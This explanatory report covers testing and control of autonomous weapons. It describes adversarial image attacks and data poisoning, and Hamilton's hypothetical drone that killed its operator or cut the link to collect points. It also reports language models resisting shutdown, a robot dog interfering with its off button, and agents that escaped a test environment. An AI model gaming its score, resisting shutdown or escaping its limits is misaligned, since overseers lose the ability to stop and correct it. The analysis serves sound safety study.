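Bad weather can confuse a robot's camera, and an enemy can deliberately mislead its sensors. Soldiers can hide a vehicle under a net, put out a decoy, or transmit a false navigation signal so that a drone miscalculates its own position. Someone with a copy of a robot's image-recognition network can also calculate which small changes to a picture will alter the network's answer most. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) mentions a well-known example in which such changes made a network label a panda as a gibbon.

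Fooling recognition software with a pattern painted on a tank is harder than doing so with an altered picture file, because the pattern has to work from many angles and distances and in changing light. However, an army that captures a few drones can test patterns on them for as long as it likes. An enemy might also tamper with the training data before the weapon exists, a hazard that Blanchard and colleagues list as data poisoning.

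People often guess wrong about which tricks will fool a military robot. The ICRC notes that machines "do not see like humans", and they make mistakes that a person never would. A ridiculous-looking disguise may defeat the software, while an expensive camouflage net that fools a sentry may not.

### Learned rules that nobody can read

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so an engineer can look up why a Phalanx treated an object as a threat. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) regards such rule-based AI as ordinary software that testers already know how to handle. A computer-vision network, by contrast, may have hundreds of millions of learned numbers, most of which have no meaning a person could state.

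If a network labels a cat as a dog in a test, Wiesbrock explains, developers have no faulty line of code to find and fix. They can train it on more pictures of cats, but that changes numbers the network also uses for other pictures. Liezenga and colleagues saw this effect when they gave their models extra training on civilian drone footage. The models got better at recognising objects from the air but worse at recognising them from the ground.

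A neural network that people can't interpret isn't necessarily random. If its internal numbers stay fixed, an ordinary image classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same picture. But a camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, and a small difference can change the answer. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, varies further because it usually picks among likely outputs at random. Cummings considers it the riskiest kind of AI to put in a weapon. Some of the evidence for this view is old, including a finding that GPT-4 was 53 per cent accurate at spatial reasoning, but more accurate models can still give varying answers.

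A weapon that keeps learning after its release would be even harder to test. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, distinguishes systems that finish training before deployment from those that update themselves in use, and argues that a legal review of the second kind lapses as their behaviour changes. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to weapons with frozen software. Cummings also writes that the vast majority of AI in today's weapons is still rule-based. Unreadable networks are therefore a growing problem, but not every armed robot uses one.

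### Parts that interact

A robot may do something dangerous even if each of its parts has passed its own tests. Suppose one program recognises vehicles and another tracks them. The first program correctly labels a tank, which then drives behind a barn. A tractor comes out on the other side. The tracking program is designed to keep following objects that are briefly hidden, so it transfers the tank's label to the tractor, and the robot misidentifies the tractor even though both programs have worked as intended.

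Information was lost between the parts of a self-driving Cruise car in San Francisco in 2023. Another car knocked a pedestrian into its path. The Cruise car detected her, braked, hit her and registered the collision. It then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the car had no sensor that covered the space beneath it, and its software did not infer that she was there from what the camera and accelerometers had just recorded.

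In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) call such effects hidden interactions and consider them more likely in systems that depend on machine learning. They warn that backup components can worsen the problem by adding complexity. The towing accident in the US Navy's drone-boat tests may have involved a hidden interaction.

### Autonomous systems that react to one another

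Two machines can also surprise their owners by responding to each other. Suppose two countries post armed drones along a border, and each programs its drones to go one alert level above whatever the other side shows, a rule that may have seemed cautious when it was written. One drone goes to level one because of a flock of birds. The opposing drone goes to level two, and the first then goes to level three. If each reaction takes a second and level five permits firing, one of the drones will be permitted to fire about four seconds after the first alert.

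Neither country would find this by testing its own drone against a passive target. Each would need the other's software, which it is unlikely to get. Friendly machines create a similar problem on a larger scale, since a swarm of 20 drones contains 190 pairs that could affect one another, not counting groups of three or more.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers can't examine every scene a weapon might meet, so they estimate its failure rate from a sample. Let *p* be the chance that it fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting *n* in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

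(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

To show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 4,740 trials in total, with no further failure. At ten flights a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. If the weapon is a loitering munition with a live warhead, each trial also destroys a munition.

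Small tests provide much less evidence of reliability than they appear to. A system that completes twenty runs without a failure could still fail up to about 14 per cent of the time. A single success, such as the one published from the Swedish test, rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 10 errors on average over 10,000 engagements. If the errors are independent, the actual number will usually lie between 4 and 17, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. Whether 10 errors are tolerable depends on what they are, because a munition that fails to explode and one that hits a bus each count as one error.

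### Why most alarms can be false

A recognition system can score well and still be wrong most of the time it reports a target, when targets are rare. For example, a classifier might flag 95 per cent of real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly pass over 95 per cent of everything else (its specificity). If it examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets, it will on average flag about 10 targets and 50 other objects, so about five in six of its reports will be wrong.

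| | Objects | Flagged as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 10 | 9.5 |
| Everything else | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 flagged objects, about 16 per cent, are targets, so an operator who approved every recommendation would attack about five wrong objects for each right one. The classifier is accurate, but non-targets are so common that the 5 per cent it wrongly flags outnumber the targets. Patriot's high share of friendly fire in 2003 came from the same imbalance.

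On a test range where 500 of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same classifier flags 475 targets and 25 other objects, so 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. A manufacturer could quote that figure honestly and still mislead a buyer who plans to use the weapon over a town. If only 10 of 1,000 objects were targets, the specificity would have to rise from 95 to about 99.9 per cent for 90 per cent of the alarms to be correct.

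The mix of test objects can also distort a simple accuracy figure. Wiesbrock gives the example of a network that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86 per cent. With the real proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the figure is 90.7 per cent, so neither test result can be used as it stands.

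### Why the test range flatters a weapon

The figure of 3,000 trials holds only if the trials are independent and resemble combat. Three thousand flights over the same field in the same week largely repeat one another. Liezenga and colleagues' 3,316 frames, for instance, came from 80 videos at two sites. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so a difference in results between the two views could also be due to landscape or weather.

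Even a well-designed sample of tests can easily miss rare situations. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 engagements, 3,000 representative trials have only about a 26 per cent chance of including it. So a weapon that always fails in that situation would probably still pass.

A sample taken before a war also can't include how the enemy will respond to the weapon. Unlike the weather, an enemy has every reason to look for the scenes in which a drone does worst. An enemy who learns that the drone ignores vehicles covered with branches will cover more vehicles with branches, so the failure rate can rise even though the drone hasn't changed.

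Software updates create the opposite problem, because they change the weapon while the environment stays the same. Strictly, the 3,000 trials apply only to the software version tested. If a company issued an update every month and wanted the same assurance each time, it would have to fly 100 trials a day. Testers can reuse some earlier evidence if an update only alters the battery display, but retraining the recognition network may affect how the weapon identifies any object. The Department of Defense guidebook lists rapid configuration changes as one reason why results from particular tests are hard to generalise.

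Battlefield results would help, but Cummings notes that armed forces are not open about performance problems. Patriot's record of 2 wrong engagements out of 11 is a rare published figure from the field. Kuntz (2025) writes that the Pentagon doesn't appear to be developing the tools it needs to assess the accuracy of military AI systematically, let alone predict it. In 2023, the US National Academies reached a similar judgement about the Air Force's ability to test AI.

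### What testing research recommends

The guidebook acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends that testers join a project at the start, while developers can still change the training data and the plan for using the weapon. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a December 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The office found that Pentagon policies only partly followed good practice on early and repeated testing, and it made 13 recommendations in response.

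Wiesbrock proposes listing every kind of scene the system should handle, estimating how often each occurs, and drawing test cases in those proportions. Testers can then calculate how many cases they need and reweight old results if the expected mix changes. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains, whose operators know the track, the signals and the local weather. An army can only guess at the mix of scenes in its next war, and the enemy will try to change it. Testers could still use the method to identify a test that used far too many easy targets.

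The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program has a property for every input within stated limits. Engineers might prove, for example, that a turret's control program never sends a firing command while the gun points outside its permitted sector. Proof avoids the problem of small samples, but it covers only what engineers can define mathematically, and nobody has yet defined how a surrendering soldier looks on camera in this way.

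Cummings puts more weight on physical test ranges, because the most common failures of self-driving cars appeared on streets and not in simulators. Ranges are expensive, so Cummings suggests that governments and companies share them and the lessons learned there. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, adds that testers should act as the enemy and try conditions that the AI never encountered in training. This is probably the most useful addition to ordinary trials, since it tests the AI against some of the ways an enemy might adapt. However, the testers may be less inventive than people whose lives depend on fooling the machine.

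Several proposals extend testing beyond the point when a weapon enters service. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) asks developers to make explicit claims about a system and keep the evidence for each claim up to date throughout the system's life. Model practices published by CNAS (2024), another American think tank, include a safe mode for when something goes wrong and a way to return to an earlier software version.

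A weapon could also carry software that detects when the scenery no longer resembles the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* compares such detectors by speed as well as accuracy. Speed matters because an alarm, like an abort order, is useless if it comes too late in the weapon's dive. The designers would also have to choose how the weapon responds to an alarm, such as by breaking off the attack or locking itself, and an enemy might set off the alarm on purpose.

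Following these recommendations requires people and rules. Cummings reports that the US government has greatly reduced its staff for testing AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the detailed advice on testing AI is mainly in supplements to the Pentagon's core guidance on buying software.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that critics hold machines to a standard no soldier meets. Soldiers panic, get tired, take revenge and misread what they see. GIGA reports the argument that autonomous weapons could reduce atrocities because stress does not impair their judgement. Human error also caused some of the worst cases of mistaken fire, such as the attack on an airliner by the USS Vincennes.

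A weapon that made 10 errors in 10,000 engagements would be an improvement if soldiers made 50 under the same conditions, but the fact that people make mistakes doesn't establish that the machine makes fewer. Comparisons with self-driving cars also need care. Cummings argues that remote human operators still help every such car, so the cars' record would reflect the combined performance of people and machines.

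A fair experiment would give the same missions, sensor pictures and rules of engagement to soldiers, to the software, and to soldiers using the software. The scenes would contain realistic numbers of civilians and friendly troops, and an opposing team could change its tactics between rounds. Researchers would count both wrong attacks and missed targets per opportunity to attack, since a weapon that never fires makes no wrong attacks. They would also record how serious each mistake was.

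An experiment comparing how often soldiers and software wrongly attack would have to be large if such errors are rare. If soldiers wrongly attack in 2 of 1,000 cases and the software in 1 of 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. If harder scenes raised the error rates to 10 and 5 per cent, about 430 trials of each would be enough. Starting with hard scenes is therefore more practical, although whichever performs better in them might not perform better on a routine patrol.

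Even if drones and soldiers made errors at the same rate, the errors would be spread differently. Soldiers differ in training, temperament and eyesight, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, whereas all drones with the same software have the same blind spots. Ten errors by soldiers might be scattered over a year and several units, while ten errors by drones might all happen in one afternoon, after the enemy has found a paint pattern that makes an ambulance look like a missile launcher.

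## Has a military robot ever disobeyed its operators?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a fielded weapon disobeying its operators, meaning that it received a valid order, could have carried it out, and pursued its own objective instead. In the closest incidents, the order never arrived, nobody gave one, or an ordinary software fault better explains the behaviour.

### Incidents that look like disobedience

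In September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own armed drones over northern Afghanistan. The MQ-9 Reaper was on a combat mission when its crew lost "positive control" of it, and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Positive control means the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands (Harwood, *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*). The crew tried repeatedly to regain control before an F-15E fighter fired a missile at the drone, which was heading for Tajikistan, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) after Pentagon documents leaked.

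The crew sent valid commands, but on this evidence the Reaper did not receive them. The Air Force did not know at the time why the connection had failed. A fault in the software that handled incoming commands would have looked much the same from the ground, and would also have been a malfunction.

A group of US Navy drone boats apparently did receive their commands. In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that used Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril, when the boats "rejected their inputs" and idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account. The boats became a hazard to other vessels, and towing them ashore took until nine the next morning. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report that people could die if nobody corrected the software configuration.

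Programs routinely reject inputs, for example when a message has the wrong format, so the word "rejected" does not imply defiance. The boats also stopped, which is what designers usually want a machine to do when its software cannot determine how to proceed. Without the logs it is impossible to tell whether the boats could have complied, but nothing in the account suggests that they had an objective the commands would have obstructed, and a configuration error is much more likely than defiance.

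Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) gives a fuller explanation of the June 2025 accident off California, in which a drone boat capsized the boat towing it. The post quotes the account in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock keeping the drone boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the drone boat had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, a rule unsuited to a boat under tow. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side.

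Manson writes that the drone had "gone rogue". But the captain of the towing boat had no means of taking control of it, so there was no order to stop that it could have disobeyed. If anything, the drone had acted on a command that nobody meant to send. After the captain fell into the water, the drone turned back and moved quickly towards the capsized boat. The 80-metre rule should have prevented this, and why it did not remains unexplained.

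A Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 provides much stronger evidence of autonomy than any of these cases, but no evidence of disobedience. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front line without designating a target. One drone's software probably chose the station's propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

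The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Operators therefore had no control after launch and could not send orders for a drone to disobey. Ukrainian specialists could read the unencrypted code that specified one drone's targets, though such access to a weapon's software is rare.

| Case | Valid order? | Received? | Could it comply? | Did its own objective override the order? |
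|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper, 2009 | Yes, repeated commands | Apparently not | Unknown | No evidence |
| Navy boats, May 2025 | Yes | Apparently | Unknown | No evidence; they idled |
| Towed boat, June 2025 | No order to stop reported | – | – | No |
| Zaporizhzhia drone, July 2026 | None after launch | Impossible | – | No |

None of this proves that disobedience has never happened. Armed forces seldom release the logs that would show it, and they don't publish every trial. If a drone doesn't respond to a command, investigators will probably suspect the radio link or a coding error first, and may stop there if either seems plausible. Pentagon records could list such a case only as a "failure". A robot that also sent its operators false reports would be even harder to catch.

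Remotely controlled robots and weapons with simple fixed rules have almost certainly never disobeyed their operators. The design of fielded weapons is better evidence for this than the lack of recorded cases. The gun on SWORDS, for instance, moved without a command because of faults such as a loose wire, but the robot had no software that could compare an order with a goal. The answer is less certain for secret prototypes whose software learned its tactics in simulation, because outsiders don't know what goals such software has or how it has behaved in tests.

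### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story of a disobedient weapon comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who described a simulated test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the society's summary of the talk at length.

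In Hamilton's account, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each attack. The drone got points for destroying sites. Sometimes the operator told it to leave a site alone, which kept it from getting those points, so it killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

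The story spread widely on social media. On 2 June, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation and suggested that Hamilton's comments were anecdotal and had been taken out of context (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society that he "mis-spoke". He said that the rogue drone was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or simulation.

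The correction doesn't quite fit Hamilton's original statement, "We were training it in simulation", which sounds like a description of a test he was involved in rather than somebody else's thought experiment. The War Zone also pointed out that Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton commanded a test group. But Hamilton was the only source for the simulation, and he withdrew the claim. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) could not verify every simulation the Air Force may have run, but concluded that there was no evidence the incident had occurred. Even in Hamilton's original account, the operator was simulated and nobody died.

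Hamilton stood by the warning, saying the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that this was a "plausible outcome". His claim is about how learning software responds to a badly designed score, and it can be checked with simple arithmetic.

### How a bad score rewards disobedience

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and its operator forbids attacks on three of the ten sites. If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and earns 70 points. If it ignores the order, it destroys all ten and earns 100. Training by trial and error reinforces whatever behaviour scores higher, so it tends to produce a drone that ignores the order, even if the drone has no hostility towards its operator and no wish to survive.

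If forbidden sites score nothing, the drone earns 70 points whether it obeys or not, so the scoring still doesn't favour obeying. A designer would want to deduct points for destroying forbidden sites as well. With a deduction of 10 points for each one, destroying all ten sites earns 70 − 30 = 40 points, compared with 70 for obeying.

The communication tower in Hamilton's story shows the weakness of penalising one kind of bad behaviour at a time. If the designers keep the original score but deduct 50 points for killing the operator, then killing the operator and destroying every site earns 100 − 50 = 50 points, less than the 70 for obeying. But destroying the tower carries no penalty and still leads to 100 points. The designers could penalise that too, but they would have to think of every other way to stop the order from arriving.

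Whether even the rule that forbidden sites score nothing works depends on its wording. If a site loses its value only when the order reaches the drone, the drone can gain by cutting the link first. If the drone scores only for sites the operator has approved, cutting the link leaves it with no points.

| Scoring rule | Obey | Ignore the order | Cut the link before any order arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
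| Every destroyed site scores 10 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| A site scores 0 once the drone receives an order to leave it | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Only sites the operator approves score 10 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Hamilton was therefore right that the outcome is plausible for software with the first kind of score, but its plausibility for a weapon depends on much more than the score.

### What the story assumes

The War Zone asked sensible questions about the supposed test. If a person had to approve each strike, how could the drone attack without approval? Why did the designers deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks, for example by setting areas where the drone could not fire? And why was there no separate switch to shut down its weapons or engine?

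In the story, the software treats the operator's refusal as one more input, and the refusal does not lock the weapon. The same software chooses the drone's actions throughout the mission to get the highest total score. It must also be able to aim at the operator and the tower, so somebody must have put both into the simulation as objects the drone could destroy. The simplest simulated operator would be a line of code that returns yes or no, which the drone would have no way to attack.

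The software must then learn that killing the operator leads to more points later. It could learn this by chance over a very large number of training runs, or by using a model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions. Either way, it would need far more freedom than a developer would have reason to give a drone meant to attack missile sites.

The weapons in service whose workings are public lack most of these features. The Phalanx, the Harpy and terminal guidance systems don't add up points over a mission or contain a representation of an operator, and a person fires the weapons on a remotely controlled robot.

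Some of these weapons contain software that developers trained to maximise a score. But an image-recognition network earns its score by labelling pictures correctly, and an order to stop doesn't affect that. The drone in the Swedish test came somewhat closer to Hamilton's story because it ranked targets by value, but TechRadar's account contains no sign that the software also assigned a value to an order to stop and compared it with a target's value.

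Future aircraft may have more of the features the story assumes. The War Zone reported that in 2023 the Air Force was preparing to fly six F-16s with autonomous software in a project at Eglin called VENOM. Even if a future weapon uses software that learned to maximise a mission score, its designers can put the firing lock in a separate circuit, where the software cannot open it. Such a lock enforces valid orders to hold fire, but it does not settle whether a robot should refuse an unlawful order to attack.

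### When a machine gains by deferring

Designers could also try to give software a reason to accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

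The robot's goal is to do what is valuable to the human, but it does not know exactly how valuable the action is. Call this value *U*, and let switching off be worth 0. A human who knows *U* and makes no mistakes will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(*U*, 0), the larger of the two numbers. On average, this can't be worse than either acting or switching off:

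E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The inequality holds because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both the average of *U* and 0. The same reasoning explains why free and accurate information never makes a decision worse on average.

For example, a robot might estimate that an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by deferring to the human and leaving the off switch working.

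Hamilton's drone differs from the robot in the off-switch game, where an operator's refusal is evidence that the action would be a mistake. The drone's score fixes the value of every site at 10 points, so a refusal doesn't change that value and is only an obstacle to earning the points.

The result is weaker if the human makes mistakes or the robot is certain. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, but the robot's confidence that the action is good varies. In the last column, the human makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time.

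| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is 60 per cent sure that its action is right still gains by deferring to the fallible human. At 90 per cent it does slightly better by acting at once, and a completely certain robot would bypass a human who made even one mistake in a thousand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reasonably say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off, but a weapon's software might apply the same reasoning to a tired operator with a poor video link.

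They also found that designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what the human wants is of little use. Their calculations of human error assume people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which is optimistic for combat. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to cover any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality.

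*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that a robot can sometimes do better by avoiding its off switch, even if the human is perfectly rational, when the two have different information. For instance, a drone that has seen a missile launcher behind a building may calculate that an operator who can't see the launcher would wrongly call off the attack.

The game also assumes that the human's answer arrives, but jamming can block it. No public description of a fielded weapon includes this kind of calculation, so for now the game is mainly a guide for designers. It gives them a reason not to build software that treats its own score as certain to be correct.

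### A robot dog and its off button

In February 2026 Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported that a robot dog run by a language model interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The robot was not military, but the result is relevant because the software sometimes acted against a person's signal to stop. Nobody has documented this in a fielded weapon.

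Critics reply that unclear instructions may explain such results. If someone tries to shut a model down halfway through a task, its instructions conflict and may not specify which takes priority. The model may then be following the instruction to finish the task, with no aim of preserving itself. Palisade found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the interference less frequent but did not eliminate it in simulation, so unclear wording may be only part of the explanation.

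In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews a similar experiment without a robot, in which thirteen language models had to solve mathematics problems. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested by making the shutdown request clearer. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear, and notes that it covered a single task in which the models could not cause significant harm.

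This is a good objection to the idea that language models have a general drive to survive. It is less reassuring if a language model is in charge of a weapon, because orders in combat are often incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. A commander may tell a drone to hold a road whatever happens and, ten minutes later, tell it to withdraw. Soldiers normally understand that the later order takes priority, and a weapon's software would have to apply the same rule every time.

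Software agents also exceeded their authorised scope outside the laboratory in 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, according to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). This is a reason not to give similar software control of a weapon without a separate lock, but it is not evidence that any fielded weapon has disobeyed an order.

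## Should a robot be able to refuse an order?

Soldiers must refuse some orders. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) cites a US Air Force pamphlet under which members of the armed forces have to obey only lawful orders. A soldier who commits a crime on orders can offer those orders as a defence, but the defence fails if the soldier knew they were unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lawyers call such orders manifestly unlawful, and soldiers have a duty to refuse them. An order to shoot prisoners is a typical example.

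Soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders makes unlawful force harder to organise, because an officer who wants prisoners shot has to find people willing to do it. The operator of a remotely controlled robot can still refuse. But with an autonomous weapon that attacks whatever its settings allow, only the person who launches it has to agree, and one person might launch hundreds. Arkin and colleagues ask whether such a robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes".

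Refusing an unlawful order is not strictly disobedience, because the order is not valid. But researchers use "disobedience" and "rebellion" for all kinds of refusal, and some of their robots reject valid orders.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to develop the best-known design for a weapon that can refuse an order. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that Arkin's team generally gets the credit for the first working program of this kind. Arkin named it the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It does not choose missions, and Arkin wrote in a United Nations paper that people must give the robot a mission and that it may use lethal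 force only in support of that mission.

A proposed attack has to pass four tests:

1. **Identification.** The robot must have identified the target with more certainty than a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor turns sensor readings and map data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compares them with prohibitions from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may use force. A single violation blocks the attack.
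3. **Obligations.** At least one of the mission's instructions must require the attack, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise the robot holds its fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that destroys the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If even the best option causes more damage than a table allows for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

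The third test is stricter than necessary, since the governor could allow any attack that no rule forbids. Arkin and colleagues also require an obligation so that investigators can trace each attack to an instruction that a person accepted. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the violated rule to the operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly troops to take the target prisoner.

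Arkin's team tested the prototype on a simulated drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. For the demonstration, the drone's other software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside the permitted attack zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The scenario was based on a 2006 decision by American forces not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

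In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would damage either building. It then allowed an attack from a point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, because the table permitted limited civilian harm for that target. The laws of war can also permit such deaths if they are unintended and proportionate. But the figures in the table were hypothetical, and the simulated drone had already identified the fighters, the hospital and the cemetery correctly. The scenarios therefore tested the governor's logic but not whether a real drone could tell fighters from mourners.

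The governor also judges each attack separately, so it could approve ten strikes on one neighbourhood that each do limited harm but together do a great deal. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes a successor that keeps a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. The paper also lists recent governors that combine learned estimates of risk with written rules. A civilian version of Arkin's design monitors interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

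### Overriding the governor

Arkin and colleagues describe an override that reverses any decision the governor makes. To permit a forbidden attack, two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation. The operator must first read an explanation of every rule the attack would violate and tick each one off. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that this report "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements".

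One person can call off an attack without explaining why. Designers can build a robot on the same rule, so that it can refuse to carry out an attack its commander wants but cannot continue one its commander has cancelled. The danger in Colonel Hamilton's story about the drone that killed its operator was a weapon that refused to stop.

The override that permits forbidden attacks is harder to defend, because the two people who must approve it could agree to commit a crime. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system errs only by not firing. But then nobody could correct a governor that had mistaken a bunker for a hospital.

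They also built a program called a responsibility advisor. Before a mission, it shows the operator each of the mission's obligations, and the operator ticks each one and types their name at the end. This is their answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who objected that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. In the published trial, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and the right warnings appeared. The trial did not show whether such warnings change what soldiers do, and soldiers may click through them without reading, as people often do with software licences.

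### Five conditions, applied to one order

Arkin's governor checks attacks that the robot's own software proposes. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) set out five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a spoken instruction. Suppose an officer tells an armed drone to fire on a house at a crossroads.

| Condition | Question for the drone's software | Possible reason to refuse |
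|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does it know how to attack a building? | It has only been programmed to attack vehicles |
| Ability | Can it do so now, and can it normally? | It has no missiles left |
| Priority and timing | Is it free to do so at this moment? | It is protecting an ambulance convoy |
| Authority | Does the speaker's role oblige it to comply? | The officer belongs to another unit |
| Permissibility | Would the attack violate a principle? | A family is sheltering in the house |

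The first three conditions are practical, such as whether the drone has any missiles left, and don't test whether an order is lawful. The fourth can stop orders from impostors and from officers who lack the authority to give them. Only the fifth would stop an unlawful order from an authorised officer.

The fifth condition in Briggs and Scheutz's program has a single principle, that a robot may decline a task that could harm anyone. Taken literally, this would let an armed robot refuse every order to shoot at a person. A military version would need the distinctions in the laws of war, such as the one between a fighter and a prisoner, which are much harder to program.

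They demonstrated the program on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. When told to walk forward off the edge of a surface, the robot replied that there was no support ahead. When the person promised "I will catch you" and repeated the order, it walked. The program lets people supply exceptions like this, and the article describes no check on whether the promise is true. Relying on the person's word is reasonable for a small robot with someone standing next to it, but an officer could get a drone with the same program to attack the house just by saying it was empty.

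When Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* raised the example of soldiers and illegal orders, Briggs credited Arkin with much of the early work. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) have since studied both when a robot should refuse and how it should phrase the refusal.

### Rebel agents and the herbicide drones

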